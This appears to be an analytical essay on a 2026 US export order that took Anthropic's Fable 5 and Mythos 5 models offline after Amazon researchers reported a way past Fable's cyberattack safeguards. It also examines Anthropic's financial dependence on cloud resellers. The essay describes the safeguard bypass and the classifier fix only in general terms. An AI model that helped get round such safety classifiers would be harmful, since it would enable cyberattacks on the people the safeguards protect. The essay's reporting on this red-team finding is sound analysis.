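GSA's clause applies only to AI that the government buys. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from all its customers. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers of a weakness in one model's safeguards. According to press reports, Amazon's chief executive told the government about the weakness. Amazon did not delist the model or change its price.

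### The release and the shutdown

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. When the company announced the first one in April, it gave access only to selected organisations, so they could fix their systems before attackers found the flaws. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first 12.

By early June, this programme, Project Glasswing, was causing friction with the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 organisations to the list of 111 they had approved. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls.

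On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable went on sale that day through channels including Anthropic's API, AWS and Microsoft Foundry (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

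Amazon's researchers tested Fable that week and found a way past some of its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

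Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*).

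Both sides agree that officials asked for a withdrawal before they ordered anything, and that Amodei thought the weakness was too narrow to justify withdrawing the model. If the deadline was 90 minutes, the option of fixing the weakness was of little practical use, because Anthropic's eventual fix required training new software.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter's post, collected by Backlist, Amodei told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out." Lutnick reportedly answered, "That's the point." Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

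### What the parties have confirmed

Jassy's warning is the best-known part of this story, but reports of it rely on unnamed sources. One told Reuters that Jassy was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials (The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026)). Other news organisations later added details, also from unnamed sources.

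| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards | Anthropic confirmed it on 30 June |
| Their report prompted the order | Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of the report; Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the weakness |
| Jassy told Bessent about it | Unnamed sources in several news reports; Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied it |
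| The government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable | One unnamed source, quoted by Politico |
| A group linked to China had already used the weakness | Unnamed sources, quoted by Semafor; Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access with it |

Amazon told GeekWire that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it does not share the details. The statement is consistent with Politico's report that the government approached Amazon, but Amazon was describing its general practice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names the Amazon researchers without saying who gave their report to the government. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, and his department declined to comment on it.

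### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times published as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

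The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it notify a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports without first making a general rule. Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the letter in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They understood it to rely on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a regulation meant to keep technology away from foreign military intelligence. They asked what evidence supported the risk of technology reaching foreign military intelligence, and whether the department had skipped the interagency consultation and public notice that the act requires before it controls an "emerging technology".

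American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic would have needed a licence before, for example, an Indian programmer on a work visa at an Ohio insurer could use Fable. It would also have needed one for its own foreign staff. Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California expert who favours export controls on AI, called the order "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadian and British employees from doing research.

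The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the model. Anthropic could have blocked customers with foreign addresses, but any American company might employ foreigners who would still have access. It therefore disabled both models for everybody, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. If Lutnick's reported reply is accurate, he understood that the order would have this effect and intended it.

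Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The legal authorities behind it were not designed for a publicly available service whose users send requests and receive answers without possessing the model. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. No court appears to have ruled on these serious objections before the department lifted the order, 18 days after imposing it.

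### Eighteen days offline

Cloud customers lost access to the models along with everyone else. The Miami Herald reported that Amazon had confirmed the shutdown affected AWS. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether any outside platform was still sending their requests to the suspended models. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, so most customers could switch to one without changing supplier.

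| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington for talks; more than 120 security and technology professionals ask the government to lift the order |
| 16 June | The talks reach an impasse |
| 18 June | Members of Congress ask Lutnick for his evidence; Politico reports that the two sides are working on a deal |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations |
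| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable returns to Anthropic's own services worldwide |

Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible", and customers on those platforms regained access soon after Anthropic's direct customers. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as risky. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique Amazon found in more than 99% of cases, and that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Officials settled for this strong defence against one known technique. They had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible with current methods.

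The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic accepted this, although it maintained that the weakness had exposed no unusual capability. It reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic said every model it tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

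Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. Andrew Morris of GreyNoise Intelligence said the information was "still a long way from dangerous".

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant weaknesses, and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended work it was already doing. Even without the order, it would probably have fixed a flaw that Amazon reported, though perhaps with a narrower fix that interrupted fewer programmers. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed its best product back online soon. The order therefore very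 probably made its safety policy stricter, at least for a time. But this pressure came from a government, and Amazon's contracts with Anthropic did nothing to enforce it.

### Why would Amazon report its own partner?

Amazon stood to lose from Fable's withdrawal because it invests in Anthropic, rents it computers and sells its models. The Next Web (2026) noted that Anthropic had promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. But Amazon might also have gained, because it develops its own models, sells those of other labs, owns part of OpenAI, and does a great deal of work for the US government.

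The most charitable explanation is that Amazon found something alarming and reported it responsibly. It apparently told Anthropic first. As a Glasswing partner and the operator of a cloud that hosts other companies' systems, it had good reason to worry about automated hacking. Jassy reportedly raised the matter during a call about something else and extended the concern to all the labs, which makes it less likely that he meant to single out Anthropic. If officials had asked Amazon for its opinion, withholding the finding would have been hard to defend.

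But responsible reporting normally means telling the company about a flaw and giving it time to fix it, as Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. Jassy went to a cabinet secretary within two days of the release. That could be justified if attackers were about to use the weakness to do serious damage, but the public evidence suggests the weakness was much less serious.

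Roytburg also quoted analysts who suspected commercial motives. David Linthicum thought Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy", and Dion Hinchcliffe pointed out that a setback for the leading lab did Amazon little harm because its own models were behind. But Amazon also stood to lose from the order, which weakens this explanation. Roytburg reported that more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter came from Anthropic, whose planned share sale the order put at risk. Amazon also lost a popular new product from its marketplace, and its own models were unlikely to win enough of Fable's customers to make up for that.

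A political motive is more plausible. Jassy would almost certainly have known that the administration distrusted Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute. If Amazon, a large contractor, had stayed silent about a flaw in its partner's model and criminals had then exploited it, the company would have faced serious political trouble in Washington. Reporting the flaw protected Amazon from that risk. Jassy could also have been sincerely concerned, and no public evidence shows that he asked for the order or expected it.

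### Would the government have acted anyway?

Amazon may have influenced the order less than the headlines suggested. If the *Post* is right, the NSA already wanted export controls before Fable was released, and so before Amazon had tested it. Officials were already angry about the additions to Glasswing. At least five other companies raised concerns, and some officials had been in open conflict with Anthropic for months.

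Some critics thought the security concern was largely a pretext. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government was using the law to hurt a company it disliked. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied that the order had any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

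However, a source close to Anthropic said officials knew about the release in advance and did not object. The government let Fable go on sale, ordered its withdrawal only the day after Jassy's call, and lifted the order once Anthropic had blocked the technique in Amazon's report. If officials had simply wanted Anthropic's best model off the market, they could have kept the order in place longer or asked for much more.

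Most likely, parts of the government already wanted to act, and Amazon's report gave them an occasion and a reason. Without it, there might have been no order that week, although another finding could easily have done the same, since every lab's safeguards have weaknesses. The administration treated the report as grounds for a recall, whereas a calmer one would have passed it to the lab for repair.

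Several kinds of record would test this account:

- The times at which Amazon told Anthropic and the government would show how long Anthropic had to respond.
- A request from officials dated before 11 June would make Amazon's report look like an answer to a question.
- Amazon's treatment of similar weaknesses in its own models and OpenAI's would be the best test of commercial bias. If it reported only Anthropic's to the government, self-interest would become much more likely.
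- A draft of the order from before Jassy's call, or NSA advice to issue one whatever the tests showed, would suggest that Amazon's part was minor.
- The other companies' messages would show whether they had found separate problems or were repeating Amazon's.

The members of Congress asked Lutnick for some of this information, including who carried out the technical evaluations and when officials first raised concerns with Anthropic. They asked him to reply by 26 June.

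### Why more sellers would not have helped

Lutnick addressed the order to Anthropic, and it covered the models wherever customers bought them. Anthropic's website and API stopped offering Fable on the same evening as the cloud platforms. Selling through more clouds would not have kept Fable available, because Anthropic could not let any of them serve a foreign customer without a licence. In February, by contrast, Hegseth had tried to put pressure on Anthropic through the companies it depended on, and their willingness to keep selling Claude made a difference.

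Leaving Amazon's cloud would not have prevented the warning either, because Fable was on public sale and any competent security team could have tested it. Amazon's researchers studied the product itself and, as far as anyone has reported, did not need to monitor customers' traffic. Amazon's advantage was that officials trusted it and its chief executive was already talking to the White House. An independent researcher with the same finding would probably have had to send it to Anthropic and wait.

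A lab could try to protect itself by showing partners less before a release. That would be bad, because outside testers find flaws the lab has missed. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might similarly discourage labs from being open with the government.

Foreign customers had even less protection. British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable when it was withdrawn. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. A hospital in Leeds would still have lost Fable if it had bought it from a different American cloud.

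### Access before release since June

Ten days before the export order, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, published as White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and gave the director of the NSA the power to decide which models are "covered frontier models". It also told them to design a voluntary framework, which would work roughly as follows:

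1. A lab asks the government whether a model it is developing is covered.
2. If so, the lab may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The lab and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public may wait longer. The executive order says that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

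OpenAI's GPT-5.6 soon showed how voluntary access could work. On 26 June, with Fable still offline, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the government reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Lawfare later noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

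The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". In its view, the government now sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets early access, and decides when the public can use it. It also argues that the export order showed labs what could happen if they refused. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also called the system an involuntary approval regime, citing Fable and GPT-5.6. An administration official had told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration.

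The case against calling it licensing is mostly legal. No published rule requires a lab to submit a model, and Just Security argued that the administration would need an existing or new statute to impose a permit system lawfully. The executive order invokes no such statute, but Lutnick's letter did, and a lab deciding whether to agree to a request has to consider that it might receive a similar letter. For the few labs with models this capable, the practical difference from licensing is small, except that a lab that agrees to a request has nothing to appeal, while one refused a licence can normally read the rule and challenge the decision.

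Some critics accept the government's aim. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is fair, open and set out in statute. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the government's benchmark as a useful foundation for mandatory review, even though the order ruled out such review.

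Early access is better for customers than a recall because it happens before anyone has built on the model. But it might not have prevented the dispute over Fable. Anthropic says the US government helped test the model's safeguards before launch. The parties still disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was, and they had no agreed scale for measuring it.

Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a weakness by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure, because other models could already do the same things. If officials accept the scale, it may make another sudden recall less likely.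 It also gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell Anthropic's models, a part in deciding which of those models' flaws count as serious.

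## Anthropic's sales through three clouds, and what more sellers would change

The order against Fable stopped Anthropic's sales everywhere because the Commerce Department sent it to Anthropic itself. If an official pressed Amazon to drop Claude, Anthropic could keep selling through Google, Microsoft and its own website. Having several sellers should therefore help a lab keep a rule that one of them dislikes. How much it helps depends on how much of the lab's revenue comes through each cloud, how readily customers would switch clouds, and whether the other clouds would drop the lab at the same time.

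Anthropic disclosed some of this in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public.

### How much revenue the clouds carry

Cloud marketplaces supplied 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) put the share at 48% for the first half of 2026. Readers can convert these percentages into approximate dollar amounts using the revenue totals in Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) and the third-quarter figure in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

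| Period | Total revenue | Marketplace share | Through marketplaces | Outside them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million | $36 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million | $262 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | $2.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion | $8.5 billion |
| January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 44% | $14.6 billion | $18.6 billion |

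Anthropic's marketplace sales were about $6.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 40% of that quarter's revenue, calculated by subtracting first-half sales from those for the first nine months. Its dependence on the marketplaces therefore seems to have peaked, at least for now. Marketplace sales kept growing, but Anthropic's other sales grew faster.

These percentages don't show whether the clouds are chokepoints, because that depends on how many marketplace customers would buy directly if they had to. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and that customers can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A company that buys Claude on Bedrock could sign up with Anthropic directly, but staying on Bedrock and switching to an OpenAI model would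 be less work.

Anthropic's revenue is concentrated enough that trying to keep its main customers after a cloud withdrew would be practical. About 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million in the year to September, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in 2026, according to McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. A sales team could call all 250 within days. Getting their legal and security departments to approve a new contract would take longer, because companies like these have the slowest approvals.

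### Fees, bills and what the clouds can see

The marketplaces deduct a fee from the payments they collect and send Anthropic the rest. Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in September and calculated that Amazon and Google kept about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents of each dollar, according to a Chinese-language summary by 龙玥 (2026), *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*.

Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the marketplace's fee as an expense. It argues that this follows accounting rules because it sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI has told investors and employees that the method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The choice of method has little effect on measures of Anthropic's dependence on the marketplaces. If Anthropic subtracted the fees from its 2025 revenue, the marketplaces' share would fall from 47% to about 43%.

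At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were due to collect 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow even where it has its own contract with the customer. But withholding payments would be a weak threat, because the sum due through the two clouds was about $545 million and Anthropic then had $20 billion in cash and short-term investments.

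Anthropic also told investors that the clouds can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could affect how they allocate computing power and how hard they promote its models. Weaker promotion is harder to detect than removal. If Amazon disliked a rule in Anthropic's usage policy, its sales staff could start recommending another lab's model to new customers. Anthropic would see only slower growth on Bedrock and would struggle to connect it to the rule, and outsiders could not make the connection at all.

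### What Anthropic owes the clouds

Anthropic has promised to spend far more on computing power from the three companies than it makes in sales through them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum amounts from the amended filing of 2 November.

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Anthropic must pay any shortfall |
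| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Anthropic must pay any shortfall; it can cancel if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 – June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft commits a breach, or cancel the part of the capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

These contracts make it expensive to leave a cloud. If Anthropic fell out with Amazon and moved its work to Google, it would still owe Amazon an average of $11 billion a year, and would also have to pay Google for the extra computers. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) quotes the prospectus on the Google contract: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference".

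Replacing computing power at short notice also costs more. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. This was the main reason it had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit the quarter before. A lab that suddenly lost a host would have to buy most of its replacement capacity under similar short-term contracts.

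In Emerson's terms, though, the commitments also make the clouds depend on Anthropic. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment is about 19% of the future business AWS customers had signed up for by the end of September. If Amazon broke the contract by cutting off Anthropic's computing power, it could lose the rest of that money. Removing Claude from Bedrock might carry no such penalty, because the sales listing and the computing contract are separate. Anthropic redacted large parts of the agreements it published, so outsiders cannot rule out a clause that links the two.

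### Shares without votes

Amazon and Google are also shareholders in Anthropic, which projected in November that they would hold 14.7% and 13.7% of its stock, respectively, after the share sale. These stakes are almost entirely economic because their Class N shares generally carry no votes, so neither company can vote out the people who write Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company controlled by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, can choose most of the directors.

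The projections assumed a price of $74 a share, but Anthropic sold at $83, so the final stakes may differ slightly. Google had agreed to buy about $10 billion of stock at the sale price, which would get it about 120 million shares instead of 135 million. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon caps its stake at 12%. This conflicts with the projection for Amazon, though the cap may use a different definition of ownership.

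Investors without votes can still influence a company that needs their money. Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic by the end of June and had another $15 billion available under a financing agreement. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic has not published. If a marketplace stopped selling Claude and revenue fell below those targets, Anthropic might lose some funding as well as sales.

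But their stakes in Anthropic also give Amazon and Google strong reasons not to hurt it. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At that price, a 14.7% stake would have been worth about $290 billion, so a 1% fall would cost Amazon nearly $3 billion. That is probably more than the clouds' combined fees from selling Claude in the first nine months of 2026.

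This protects Anthropic's business better than it protects its safety policy. An investor worried about the share price wants a dispute with the government to end quickly, and the quickest way may be for the lab to give in.

### Anthropic's case for selling through clouds

In its prospectus, Anthropic presents its arrangement with the clouds as a competitive advantage. It argues that their sales networks let it reach their existing customers on a scale that no single organisation could easily match. It also told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and acknowledged that relying on a few partners creates conflicts of interest and could harm its access to computing power.

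The figures are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. Marketplace sales rose from $5 million in 2023 to $2.2 billion in 2025, when Anthropic was still a small company that could not have hired enough salespeople to visit every large business. Sixteen cents on the dollar is a reasonable price for reaching those customers. But sales outside the marketplaces also rose over the same period, from $36 million to $2.4 billion, so some marketplace customers would presumably have bought Claude anyway.

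A further argument, more directly about safety, is that a lab with a lot of revenue can afford to turn down a customer that wants it to loosen its rules. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, and Anthropic now earns that much in about half a day. Selling through clouds helped Anthropic grow to where it could easily do without the Pentagon's money, but it also let Hegseth threaten the company through those clouds.

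### What three sellers protect against

Suppose that three platforms each carry 16% of a lab's revenue and each has a 5% chance of withdrawing in any given year. Together they carry 48%, about the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through the three clouds in the first half of 2026. The equal split and the 5% are only for illustration. Amazon and Google carried nearly all of Anthropic's marketplace sales in 2025, and nobody has a sound estimate of how likely a withdrawal is.

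Before any customers move, the expected loss in a year is:

3 × 16% × 5% = 2.4% of revenue

This is the same whether the platforms make their decisions separately or together. The difference is in how the losses are distributed.

| Platforms that withdraw | Revenue affected | Probability if they decide independently | Probability if one demand moves them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.7% | 95% |
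| One | 16% | 13.5% | 0% |
| Two | 32% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Three | 48% | 0.0125% | 5% |

If the three platforms decide independently, the lab will lose access to one about every seven years and will almost never lose all three in the same year. If they all act on the same demand, the lab will lose access in fewer years, but it will be 400 times as likely to lose all three in a given year.

Now suppose that when one platform leaves, customers accounting for 70% of its sales of the lab's models move to another seller. The lab then loses 30% of 16%, or 4.8%, of its revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, that would be about $3.3 billion a year, a painful but bearable loss.

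What happens when all three leave depends on where those customers would have gone. If they would all have bought directly from the lab, they can still do so, and the lab loses 30% of 48%, or 14.4%. If they would all have moved to another of the three clouds, they now have nowhere to go, and the lab loses the full 48%. The expected yearly loss when one demand moves all three platforms is:

5% × 48% × (1 − *d*)

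*d* is the share of marketplace customers who would buy directly. The expected loss is 0.72% of revenue when *d* is 70%, the same as when the platforms decide independently, and 2.4% when *d* is zero. An estimate of how many customers switch after losing one cloud would therefore be misleading unless it separated those who buy directly from the lab from those who move to another cloud.

Adding a fourth platform may not help. If the lab spreads the same 48% of revenue evenly over four platforms and all four would comply with the same demand, it still has a 5% chance of losing 48%. If the fourth would refuse, only 36% of revenue is affected, and if 70% of the affected customers move to the fourth platform, the lab loses 10.8%. One seller that would refuse the demand would therefore help the lab more than several that would comply, provided it has enough computing capacity for the new customers.

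For a lab deciding whether to give up a rule, the size of the threatened loss matters more than the yearly average. Refusing a demand that puts 4.8% of revenue at risk is an ordinary business decision, but losing 48% could endanger a company with large fixed costs. Anthropic could survive a 48% loss for a while. At its third-quarter pace, it would lose about $33 billion a year. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, but also $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months. A younger lab with the same share of sales on the clouds but little cash would be under much more pressure to give in.

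### Why the three clouds might act together

A cloud provider may drop a lab for reasons that don't apply to the other providers. Amazon, for example, might quarrel with Anthropic over fees or decide to favour its own models. Google and Microsoft would then have a strong incentive to take on the customers who had been buying Anthropic's models through Amazon, so having three sellers protects a lab well against commercial disputes.

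Political pressure is different because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are vulnerable to it in many of the same ways. All three are American companies, subject to the same export laws, regulators and prosecutors, and all three supply the Pentagon. An official can therefore threaten them all at once, as Hegseth did in February, and a clause in GSA's standing contracts would apply to every reseller at about the same time.

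The cloud companies may also all drop a lab without a common order, as Parler's suppliers dropped Parler after the Capitol riot. If Amazon dropped a lab on national security grounds, Google's lawyers would have to explain why Google hadn't done the same.

However, the three clouds would not necessarily all give in to a threat they share, and none of them dropped Claude for ordinary customers after Hegseth's threat. A demand on all three may even be less credible than a demand on one, because the Pentagon depends on them too. The chance of a joint withdrawal may therefore be much lower than 5% a year, but it would still be far higher than the 0.0125% that comes from treating the clouds as independent. A lab that relied on the 0.0125% figure would badly underestimate its risk.

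### Direct sales, smaller clouds and the lab's own data centres

OpenAI also sells through several clouds, but most of those clouds have the same exposures. A lab that wants a more independent way to sell has four main options.

| Route | Whose computers run the model | Remaining exposure to American pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | Largely the hyperscalers' | Through the hosts, and through the lab |
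| Smaller American clouds | Their own | The same laws, and usually less power to resist |
| Clouds based abroad | Their own, usually with American chips | Less through informal requests; full exposure to orders addressed to the lab |
| Data centres the lab controls | The lab's, often with leased chips | Through chip suppliers and lenders, and through the lab |

**Direct sales** already bring in more than the marketplaces do. They raise *d*, the share of customers who can stay with the lab after a joint withdrawal. A lab can prepare by getting its large marketplace customers to approve a direct contract in advance, even if they keep buying through Amazon. The part of the direct business that depends on the app stores is fairly small for Anthropic. Usage fees made up about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Subscriptions supplied the rest, and many of them were probably bought on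 the web or by employers.

Anthropic can fall back on direct sales only while it has computers to run Claude. If the three clouds delisted Claude and also stopped renting computers to Anthropic, the loss could be well above 48%.

Smaller clouds reduce this danger. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic has deals with Lambda and Nscale and has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai. Agreements with Elon Musk's SpaceX group could supply up to $84.5 billion of capacity through 2029 and are easier to cancel than the big clouds' contracts. But these companies supply computers and would not replace Amazon's sales force. SpaceX also supplies the Pentagon, and Musk controls a competing lab. A small cloud that depends heavily on one government customer might give in to informal pressure that Microsoft would ignore.

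Clouds based abroad are most useful against jawboning (informal pressure from officials), because an American official has less to offer a European company with no federal contracts and less to threaten it with. The United States supplied almost two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症”* (2026). Foreign clouds could in principle serve the customers elsewhere, who bring in about a third.

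Foreign cloud companies are not necessarily independent of the hyperscalers, though. Nscale is British, but Microsoft is one of its largest customers. The export order on Fable would also have applied to a foreign seller. And if a lab sells through a French or Gulf cloud, that country's government gains a company it can pressure.

Data centres under the lab's control do the most to separate its service from the companies that sell it. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by leasing chips from Broadcom, an American chipmaker, under agreements worth about $161.2 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). But leased chips still need a building, power and staff, and a lab that gets these from a hyperscaler has gained little independence.

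The lease also makes Broadcom a creditor. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom rent every quarter, and Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of it as notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest a year, added to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion if unpaid for five years. The rate on new notes rises to 13% during what the contract calls a breach period. A lab whose revenue fell sharply would have trouble paying Broadcom, though Broadcom has no marketplace from which to remove Claude. Broadcom also makes AI chips designed by Google, so this route may still depend partly on Google.

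Each option costs money that a lab could spend on research. For most labs, the cheapest useful step is probably to get direct contracts approved in advance and keep some spare capacity with a host outside the three big clouds. Building data centres makes sense mainly for a company that needs them anyway.

### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have studied many of the same ties between labs and clouds, but they want to know whether a cloud company can weaken its rivals or overcharge its customers.

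Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the main partnerships and blocked none. In 2024 it decided that it lacked jurisdiction over Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because Anthropic's British business was too small, and over Google's because Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it reached a similar decision on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, finding that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control.

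Those decisions are weak evidence about Anthropic's position today. In 2024 Anthropic had revenue of $386 million, made less than a third of it through marketplaces, and had not yet signed the $276 billion of minimum commitments. Non-voting shares are also weaker evidence of independence than they seem, because contracts can create dependence as easily as votes can.

A separate CMA inquiry into cloud services found in July 2025 that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power in Britain and that fewer than 1% of customers switched providers each year. It attributed the low switching rate partly to technical barriers and fees for moving data out, and recommended that the CMA consider using its newer powers to set binding rules for both companies. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether AWS and Azure should face the stricter duties that EU law places on digital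 "gatekeepers".

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for labs to switch cloud providers and could give those providers sensitive information about the labs' technology and business, but the study did not require the companies to change anything. In March 2025, the Justice Department dropped a proposal in its case over Google's search monopoly to force Google to sell its stakes in AI companies.

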